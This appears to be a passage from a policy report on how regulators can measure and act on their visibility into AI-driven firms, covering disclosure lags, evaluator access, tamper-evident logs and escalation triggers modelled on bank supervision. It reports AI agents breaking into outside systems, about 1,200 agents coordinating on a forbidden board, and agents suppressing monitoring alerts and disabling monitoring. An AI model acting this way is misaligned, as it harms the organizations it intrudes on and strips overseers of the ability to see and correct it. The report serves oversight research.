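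Official registers can give a first count of entities without a human controller. A British company may state that it has no controller to report, and the register publishes this. Most such companies probably have an innocent reason, such as five shareholders with 20% each. An examiner would learn more by checking whether the company has staff, whether an AI agent signs its contracts, and whether the named director can explain three recent decisions without asking the agent.

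She could also search the register for people who direct an implausible number of companies. A director of 400 companies who works 160 hours a month has 24 minutes a month for each. That may be enough for companies that do nothing, but not for one that makes 3,000 loans a month.

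## How would a regulator know that it is seeing less?

A regulator has difficulty noticing information that never reaches it. Regulator visibility is how much of an organization's relevant activity a public authority can observe, verify and understand in time to act. A regulator cannot measure this directly, because it would first have to know everything the organization did. But it can track how long news of an incident takes to arrive and who reveals the incident first. It can also track how often the organization refuses or delays answers, how many of its claims an outsider has checked, and how many qualified people are available to check them.

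The best data come from incidents, mostly in 2026, in which AI companies' agents broke into other organizations' systems or used them without permission.

### How long the news takes

Disclosure lag is the time between an event and the day somebody tells the affected party, a regulator or the public about it, so one incident can have three different lags. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave both dates, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. They are 84 days apart, but it was already June 19 in Australia when the agent got in, so the lag was 83 days in either country's time.

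Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents released by the Australian government, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company therefore took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least another 29 to tell the agency. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A regulator should record the two delays separately, because better monitoring would shorten the first and a legal deadline would shorten the second.

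The government also had delays. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on September 15, the prime minister's office heard on September 19, and Albanese told the public on September 23, 97 days after the breach.

The table gives disclosure lags for this and other incidents, with a range where only the month is known.

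| Incident | Date of event | Who disclosed it, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | OpenAI to the government, September 10; Albanese to the public, September 23 | 83 or 84 days; 97 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | 5 days; 10 days |
| Dormant German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Reuters, early September | About 3 to 6 months |
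| File put on a hosting site (OpenAI) | October 2025 | OpenAI, September 16 | 320 to 350 days |
| Files shared over the public internet (OpenAI) | April 2026 | OpenAI, September 16 | 139 to 168 days |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, July 30 | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Incident at Meta | Unclear | Meta | "Months" |

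OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives the dates of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI deserves little credit for the short lag, since the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

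The last two rows rest on weaker evidence. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, dates the Google incident to May and calls it the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's incidents began in April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says of Meta only that it disclosed an incident months afterwards, as did Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also describes the two file uploads, which were less serious than the break-ins.

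A rising average lag can be a sign of improvement. Suppose the lender's agents cause ten incidents in a year. The lender notices four and reports each one ten days after it happened. It then searches its old logs and reports the other six, each after 300 days. The average lag rises from ten days to 184, although the regulator now knows about all ten incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a search like this, which covered billions of agent runs. A regulator could avoid punishing such searches by comparing lags only for incidents that happened in the same period, and by reporting the time from discovery to disclosure separately.

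OpenAI has since set itself targets of publishing incidents within six business days if they are "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's email quoted in Information Age. In the Medicare case, it took about 20 business days from recording the breach to tell the agency. Neither target covers cases that need a long investigation, and those may be the ones a regulator most needs to hear about.

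### When more reports mean better visibility

The number of incidents a firm reports depends on how many happen, what share the firm notices, and what share of those it passes on. Suppose the lender's agents cause 20 incidents one year, and the lender notices ten and reports two. The next year it monitors its agents better and has a reporting deadline. The agents cause 15 incidents, and the lender notices 12 and reports all of them. Reports rise sixfold, although there are fewer incidents.

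A drop in reports can also mean that the regulator is seeing less, and the mix of cases offers a clue. Minor incidents usually outnumber serious ones, so if a firm's reports still include serious incidents but no longer include minor ones, the firm has probably stopped reporting minor incidents. The tenth metric that Chan and colleagues propose is the number and severity of attempts by AI systems to subvert a company's research, which they suggest governments collect confidentially. The count could rise just because a company built a better detector, so the company should report changes to its detectors along with the count.

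OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misbehaviour by its models in September. It called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, and warned that the new reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. If OpenAI publishes 20 reports next year instead of six, the increase alone will not show whether its models have become worse.

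The share of a firm's incidents that outsiders reveal first is harder for the firm to manipulate. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* gives two examples. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. OpenAI officials also knew that the company's agents had hijacked the German wiki but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

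This share depends heavily on which incidents a regulator counts. The public first heard of all four of the Medicare, Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems incidents from someone other than OpenAI. Adding the two file uploads makes it four out of six. But California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the four are among those 80, and the attorney general heard of all the others from OpenAI, the share is about 5%. A regulator therefore needs to fix its definition of an incident and specify who had not been told.

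A regulator can roughly estimate how many incidents remain hidden by comparing two independent lists. Suppose the lender reports 40 incidents in a year. Its customers and its bank, who haven't seen that list, report ten, six of which are also on the lender's list. The lender seems to be reporting about 60% of its incidents, so there were probably about 67 in total (40 ÷ 0.6), about 27 of which it didn't report.

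This estimate will be too low if some incidents are easy for everyone to notice, because the two lists will overlap more than they would by chance. Both lists will include an incident in which an agent sends 5,000 customers the wrong bill, for example, but may miss one in which an agent quietly deletes a file. The method also fails with incidents that are already public, since journalists rarely investigate what a company has announced. The regulator would therefore have to collect both lists confidentially.

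### Refused requests, unchecked claims and too few staff

A regulator can also track how companies respond when it asks for information. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

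The dispute shows why a simple response rate would mislead. A company can reach 100% by answering every question on time with material from its own website, and the regulator would learn nothing. For each request, a regulator should record whether the answer arrived by the deadline, was complete, and contained anything that was not already public. It should also keep a list of the questions it wanted to ask, including those it did not send. Suppose the lender answers 18 of 20 requests and refuses the two that concern its agents' logs. If the examiner leaves those two out next year and the lender answers the other 18 again, its response rate rises from 90% to 100%.

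An organization can legitimately refuse a request that is too broad or that asks for lawyers' confidential advice. A rising refusal rate is therefore more informative if the regulator's requests have stayed about the same.

Calculating the share of claims that have been independently checked requires a list of all the claims. Suppose a lender makes 40 factual claims about its AI agents in an annual report, and an auditor examines the evidence for ten and confirms eight. The lender should report that outsiders have checked 10 of its 40 claims (25%) and confirmed 8 of the 40 (20%). If it reports only that 80% of the checked claims were correct, readers may not realize that the auditor didn't check the other 30.

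Such checks do find problems. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. METR's later review criticized Anthropic's staff survey and also concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A company can also omit a claim it promised to make. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that this may have broken state law. The list of claims should therefore include every promised assessment, so that missing ones count as unchecked.

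All of this work needs people who understand AI systems. A regulator with four AI specialists and 20 lenders using agents has one specialist for every five firms. If the number of firms using agents grows to 200, each specialist must cover 50, though the regulator's budget and total headcount have not changed. The ratio should count only people who can find a fault in an agent's logs. A regulator could test its staff for this skill by planting faults, as it would test a firm's own reviewers.

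### What the law makes visible

Several new laws require AI developers to report incidents, but they cover only developers of the most capable models. The table shows these developers' duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal-use summaries normally every three months | In force since January 1, 2026 |
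| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026 |
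| EU code of practice | The same, with more detail | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, for companies that sign it |

All four also require developers to write down how they manage severe risks. New York has required developers to register since November, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

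If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and started when OpenAI recorded it on August 12, New York's would have expired on August 15, the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches on August 17, and California's on August 27. OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10. But none of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a deadline that starts on discovery may even give a company a reason to look less hard for breaches.

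The reports would also have gone to Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to tell the victim, so Australia would still have depended on OpenAI's email or on another government telling it.

California's deadline would probably never have started, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a statistics portal and hurts nobody seems to meet neither test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and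 compromise confidential information. This would address both the narrow definition and the incentive not to look.

SB 53 reveals more about internal use than the other laws, since a developer has to send the state its summaries even if it never releases the model. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and may set a different schedule if it is reasonable. The state keeps the reports confidential, so a journalist would have to wait for the anonymized annual summaries that begin in 2027. The EU's rules mainly apply once a company puts a model on the market, so they would reveal little about a model that a developer used only for its own research, though the code expects signatories to assess risks before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

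Our lender has no duties under any of the American laws, because it uses AI models but does not develop them. In the EU, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and their providers will have to keep logs and report serious incidents. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, a financial regulator has to rely on its existing powers to demand records.

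### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a company and can examine its internal systems. They could see an incident that no law requires the company to report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. By December both companies had started to do so, on quite different terms.

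Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table combines information from the NDTV article, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

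| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic may make narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
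| METR at OpenAI | Material for two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, under "agreed access" | Reports to follow |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and flagged behaviour; OpenAI may withhold information | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Reports to follow |
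| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In OpenAI's pilot, Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo interviews, and it acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and thinks the work is valuable, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

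OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it too, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The accord provides for outside auditors, a weaker promise than giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

Even METR's terms at Anthropic leave the company considerable control. Anthropic chose its evaluator and, as METR's November review showed, can remove much of the evidence that readers would need to check the findings. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the state, which can demand documents and punish a bank that withholds them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot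 audit a frontier AI lab". With about 30,000 agents running at once, there is one METR evaluator for every 5,000 agents.

Six people could still learn a lot by sampling, as long as they choose the samples. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access. It and the other evaluators could do this in numbers by reporting how many requests they made, how many the company granted, how many employees they interviewed in private, how many passages the company redacted, and how many days passed between the final draft and publication. If the company granted 95% of requests one year and 60% the next, readers would know that the evaluators were seeing less, even without knowing what the company had withheld.

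### Could AI agents be easier to audit than people?

Regulators may see more of an AI-driven organization than of an ordinary one. A loan officer leaves a signature and perhaps a short note, while an AI agent's logs can include every document it opened, every message it sent and the reasoning it wrote down. For this reason, Chan and colleagues consider an agent's work more auditable than a person's.

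The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. Investigators would rarely find such a complete record of a conspiracy among 1,200 people.

Regulators are also adopting AI. The FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", according to National Law Review (2026). It is building an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, using data that grow by a billion rows a day. It is also preparing AI tools to help it oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028. Britain's competition authority already scans public tenders for signs of collusion among bidders, and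 plans to use AI agents to detect harm to consumers.

Automation could narrow the oversight gap if the regulator can get the records, the firm cannot secretly change them, and somebody can interpret them.

To get the records, the regulator first has to know which agents exist. If the lender keeps a register of its agents, as described earlier, the regulator can check what share of the firm's activity comes from registered agents. Suppose the lender's bank lists 2,400 automated payments in a month, and 2,160 of them carry the identifier of a registered agent. The other 10% came from something the regulator doesn't know about. This check works only if payments carry such identifiers. The FCA is developing a framework for AI agents in finance that will cover their identity and delegated authority, which could make the check routine. The regulator should also measure how long the lender takes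 to hand over a complete log after an unannounced request.

Agents, as well as managers, could tamper with the logs. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A firm can make later changes to its logs detectable with a hash, a short code computed from text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and every evening the lender sends the latest hash to the regulator. If someone rewrites Tuesday's entry on Friday, the hashes of all the later entries change and no longer match what the regulator received.

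A regulator cannot tell from an agent's log alone whether the entries were true when the agent wrote them, or whether the agent recorded everything it did. The regulator needs records from a bank, a supplier or customers to find what is missing.

Interpreting the records may be the hardest part. United Nations University's *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* argues that a data scientist, a board member and a regulator can draw very different conclusions from the same dashboard. It adds that people start working towards whatever the system measures, so the figures can improve while the underlying performance gets worse.

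The Hugging Face investigation had this problem despite its excellent records. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had a total of six days on site. If each had spent eight hours a day reading one message a minute, together they would have read 8,640 of the 70,000 messages, or about 12%. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that these had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

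The FCA's agents may do better, since transaction reports have a standard format, unlike the logs of 1,200 improvising agents. But false alarms could still overwhelm its staff. If an agent checked 9,000 firms a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to investigate 90 innocent firms daily. And if the regulator's agents run on the same model as the lender's, they may overlook the same mistakes.

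A regulator can measure its own understanding with fairly little effort. It could give the same 50 decision records from a lender to two examiners, or to an examiner and an AI system, and have each decide separately whether the lender followed the law. If they disagree about 20 of the 50, the regulator already has more records than it can interpret, and collecting more logs from the lender would not help much.

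## Which readings should trigger stronger oversight, and what should follow?

Even when examiners can read a lender's records and agree on what the records mean, they may not act on a bad reading. They might wait for another quarter's figures or accept the lender's promise to improve. A trigger is a reading, fixed in advance, that requires someone to take a specified step. Because it is fixed in advance, people argue about what is alarming before they know which firm will set it off.

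### The parts of a trigger

A rule that regulators "should act if human oversight declines" doesn't require anyone to take a specific action. A usable trigger specifies seven things before the first reading arrives. The table gives an invented trigger for the lender, based on its agents' consequential actions. These are defined here as paying out loans above $10,000, changing the pricing rule and deleting records.

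| Part | Question to settle | Answer for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What does someone count, and how often? | The share of agents' consequential actions that a person approved beforehand, each quarter |
| Threshold | Which reading is bad? | Anything below 50% |
| Verification | Who checks the figure? | An outside auditor, who compares the approval log with the bank's list of payments |
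| Responsibility | Who must act, and by when? | A named official at the regulator, within 14 days |
| Required step | What must happen? | An outside audit of the lender's approvals |
| Appeal | Who hears a challenge, and does the step wait? | A separate panel decides within 60 days, and the audit goes ahead meanwhile |
| Release | What ends the step? | Two consecutive quarters at 60% or more |

The release condition is stricter than the threshold because a lender near 50% would otherwise enter and leave the regime every quarter. Naming an official makes inaction visible, since anyone can ask her on the fifteenth day what she did. The required step does not wait for the appeal, because a lender could then gain two months just by filing one. But harsher steps need faster appeals, since a wrongful suspension could ruin a firm in two months.

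Few proposals for AI settle all seven. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels that rank the severity of a situation, but they leave concrete measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

### A ladder of responses

A regulator whose only option is to close a firm will probably hesitate too long. A ladder gives it cheaper steps to take sooner.

| Step | What the lender must do | Cost to a lender that turns out to be well controlled |
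|---|---|---|
| More reporting | Report monthly instead of quarterly, and list every incident | A few days of staff time |
| Outside audit | Let an auditor plant test cases and question the people responsible | A fee and some disruption |
| Restored sign-offs | Have a person approve consequential actions again | Reviewers' wages and slower loans |
| Limits on agents' authority | Cut agents' spending limits and remove their permission to change prices or delete records | Lost business |
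| Suspension | Stop agents from making new loans | Possibly the whole business |

Stronger steps should require better evidence. Since most alarms from even a good test can be false, as we saw earlier, one alarm may justify an audit but not a suspension. The audit then provides evidence for or against going further. A regulator should still be able to skip steps if agents are harming people now.

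Restoring sign-offs is practical if the list of actions is short. At 15 minutes each, approving 100 large loans a month takes 25 hours. Approving 2,000 small ones as well would take another 500 hours, or the work of about three employees. The lender should also keep its automated checks to catch agents' mistakes, because the main purpose of the sign-off is to let a person refuse an unlawful order and answer for the decision.

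A regulator can credibly threaten to suspend a lender's agents only if the lender can operate without them. If nobody left at the firm can assess a loan, suspension would cut off new borrowers, and the regulator may decide against it. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the lender, well before any crisis, to show that it can run for a month without agents. A suspension order should also be narrow, because agents that stop all work will stop crediting borrowers' repayments.

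### The precedent in bank supervision

American bank supervisors have had such a ladder for decades. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to sort insured banks into five categories by capital and take harsher steps as capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it shows how much the bank can lose before depositors' money is at risk.

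The table gives the thresholds from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a rule of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The leverage ratio divides capital by all of a bank's assets, while the other ratios give riskier assets more weight. Tier 1 and common equity are narrower definitions of capital.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
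|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

A bank must meet all four minimums to count as adequately capitalized, and missing any one makes it undercapitalized. It becomes critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity, another measure of capital, is 2% of its assets or less. A bank with $1 billion in assets and $45 million in capital has a leverage ratio of 4.5%. If it loses $10 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to about 3.5% and the bank is undercapitalized. A second $10 million loss lowers the ratio to about 2.6%, making the bank significantly undercapitalized.

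The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) describes the restrictions on an undercapitalized bank. The bank may not pay dividends, and it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It needs permission to open branches or enter new lines of business, and it may grow only under strict conditions.

A significantly undercapitalized bank also faces limits on executives' pay and at least one other measure, such as having to sell new shares or dismiss its executives. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver to take it over. The regulator can choose another step only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that step would work better. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one.

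The bank rules specify procedures as carefully as thresholds. According to the OCC, a bank has 15 days to report an event that would put it in a lower category. It normally gets at least 14 days to respond before an order is issued, but the FDIC can act without notice, and such an order generally stays in force during an appeal. Any company that controls an undercapitalized bank must guarantee the restoration plan until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, for four consecutive quarters.

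### What happened in 2008 and 2023

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that more than 300 insured banks had failed, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every failed bank that had gone through prompt corrective action caused the fund a loss, and these losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had not.

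This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the framework because it covers only banks that failed. Regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action encourages banks to raise more capital, and the comparison leaves out any bank that did so and survived. Still, the law was meant to limit losses to the fund, and it did not prevent very large ones.

GAO attributes much of the problem to the choice of measurement. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate before its capital does, and by the time capital falls below the standard, the bank may be beyond saving. Measures of loan quality and liquidity (whether a bank has enough ready cash) were important predictors of failure. Regulators often had warnings, as more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But in many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days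 before the bank failed or entered the process.

The mandatory steps depended on a measurement that changed late, and regulators did not have to act on the early warnings. A trigger for AI-driven firms would have the same flaw if it relied on court judgments or confirmed harm to customers. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts and other stakeholders it surveyed agreed that the framework needed changes. They warned that the details would determine whether any change worked.

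Twelve years later, regulators still had not added a trigger based on anything except capital. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other. In its April 2023 review, *Bank Regulation*, GAO blamed risky business strategies, weak liquidity and poor risk management. Between 2019 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. Much of this growth relied on uninsured deposits, which customers are more likely to withdraw in a panic.

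A capital trigger detects these problems only after they cause losses. A rule requiring an outside review of any bank whose assets more than doubled over that period would have covered both banks. It would also have covered some healthy ones, which is tolerable if the rule requires only a review.

The Federal Reserve rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until it downgraded the bank in June 2022. It started work on an enforcement action that August but had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. The framework partly accounted for such problems, because the OCC's rule allows regulators to treat a bank with poor management or liquidity as if it were in a lower category. But the rule makes this optional and requires the regulator to offer a hearing first.

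GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that regulators had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018. It found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a minor concern to an enforcement action often weren't clear or specific. Identifying the problems five years early was of little use without clear rules about who had to act and what they had to do. The report cites FDIC estimates that the failures cost the insurance fund $20 billion for Silicon Valley Bank and $2.5 billion for Signature.

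### Halting work that nobody can explain

For AI companies, a trigger for stronger oversight can be based on how well people understand the company's research. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and ask the people responsible how it works, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to work out answers. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must understand each important aspect. The team does not have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what researchers in the field understand.

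The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team stops developing that work, and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it, including systems for internal use. Work resumes when the auditors verify that somebody now understands it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal to a review board.

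This specifies nearly every part of a trigger, but the threshold, "adequate" understanding, depends on the auditors' judgment. Bodkin and colleagues want a pilot, which no company has yet run, to test whether two auditors agree on at least 90% of their ratings. They suggest about 22 audits over three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy.

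The number of failures that triggers escalation also needs to be chosen carefully. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But if only 5% would fail, the chance is still 58%. Escalating only after three failures would distinguish these cases much better, because a company with the higher failure rate would reach three 84% of the time and one with the lower rate only 5% of the time.

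At the lender, an examiner could pick the pricing rule and ask the managers responsible to explain it. Their answers would show whether the agents had changed it without anyone noticing. But a chief executive who had ordered the agents to overcharge one group of borrowers might explain the rule perfectly. Comprehension audits are therefore better at showing whether management has lost control of its agents than whether outsiders have lost control of management.

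### Limits on computing and delays on use

Bodkin and colleagues also describe proposals by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power companies may use for capabilities research, and to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. These standing limits would apply to every company, whatever its readings, but a regulator could also require them when a reading triggers stronger oversight.

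A cap requires a definition of capabilities research, and companies would have a reason to relabel work that serves both safety and capability as safety research. Anthropic now counts such work as capability work. A fixed cap also becomes looser as methods improve. If researchers learn to get the same result with half the computing, they can make twice as much progress under the same cap.

A delay gives evaluators time to test a model before thousands of agents run on it. It would have to start on a date that outsiders can verify, or a company could keep a model nominally "in training" while using it. The lender might similarly run each new model alongside the old one for 30 days, without using it to decide loans, and give the examiner a list of the cases where their results differed.

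### Developers' own commitments to pause

Some AI companies have set their own triggers. Their safety frameworks typically require safeguards, or a pause, when a model reaches a dangerous capability or shows signs of misalignment. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these triggers concerns whether staff still understand the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how far they have automated their research, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

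Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The policy is now built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which belong on the lowest step of the ladder.

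If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Such a condition is meant to avoid this, but it makes a pause depend on the competition as well as on the danger. If three companies were level and all had dangerous models, each could truthfully say that it had no lead, and none would stop. Transformer titled its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which seems a fair description of what is likely when companies are closely matched.

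Bodkin and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken comprehension audits, and they think the best remedy is an outside mandate on all competing companies. They also note that companies compete on safety to some extent, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host evaluators. The bank rules avoid much of the problem because they apply to every insured bank, so a bank that has to stop growing knows that a rival with the same capital would have to stop too.

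### A worked case

Suppose the lender's headcount stays at 50 for a year while the number of consequential actions its agents take rises from 200 a month to 1,000. The share of these actions that a person approves falls from 60% to 20%. Staff still approve more actions than before (200 a month instead of 120), but the number that nobody approves rises tenfold, from 80 to 800. The average disclosure lag also rises, from 5 days to 40.

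The table compares this lender with two others. One, a careful automator, has cut staff and given its agents far more work, but people still approve the same share of that work. The other, a light user, has people approve a smaller share than before, but it hardly uses agents.

| | Headcount | Agents' consequential actions a month | Share approved | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 50 → 50 | 200 → 1,000 | 60% → 20% | 5 → 40 days |
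| Careful automator | 50 → 20 | 200 → 1,000 | 60% → 60% | 5 → 5 days |
| Light user | 50 → 50 | 10 → 10 | 60% → 20% | 5 → 5 days |

A regulator could choose among several rules for raising an alarm:

| Rule | The lender | Careful automator | Light user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount falls by a fifth | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Agents' actions double | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Approval is below 50% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
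| Headcount falls by a fifth and approval is below 50% | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Agents' actions double, and approval is below 50% or lag is above 30 days | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Every rule with a single threshold either misses the lender or flags a firm that needs less attention. Requiring an exposure measure and a control measure to worsen together avoids both mistakes, but only if the exposure measure is suitable. If headcount is the exposure measure, the rule misses the lender, because the lender kept its 50 employees and gave them other work.

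The combined rule can miss a loss of control where exposure is already high. If agents took 1,000 consequential actions a month at the start of the year, approval could collapse while exposure stayed level, and the rule would not trigger an alarm. The regulator should therefore count exposure as bad if it is either high or rising. A bad control reading alone could still lead to monthly reporting, a proportionate response to the light user.

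Now suppose the lender leaves the number of agents' actions out of its report, saying that its systems don't record it. If the regulator ignores missing figures, the lender can avoid triggering the combined rule by measuring less. If an audit costs $50,000 and the fine for an incomplete report is $5,000, the lender also saves $45,000 by leaving the number out.

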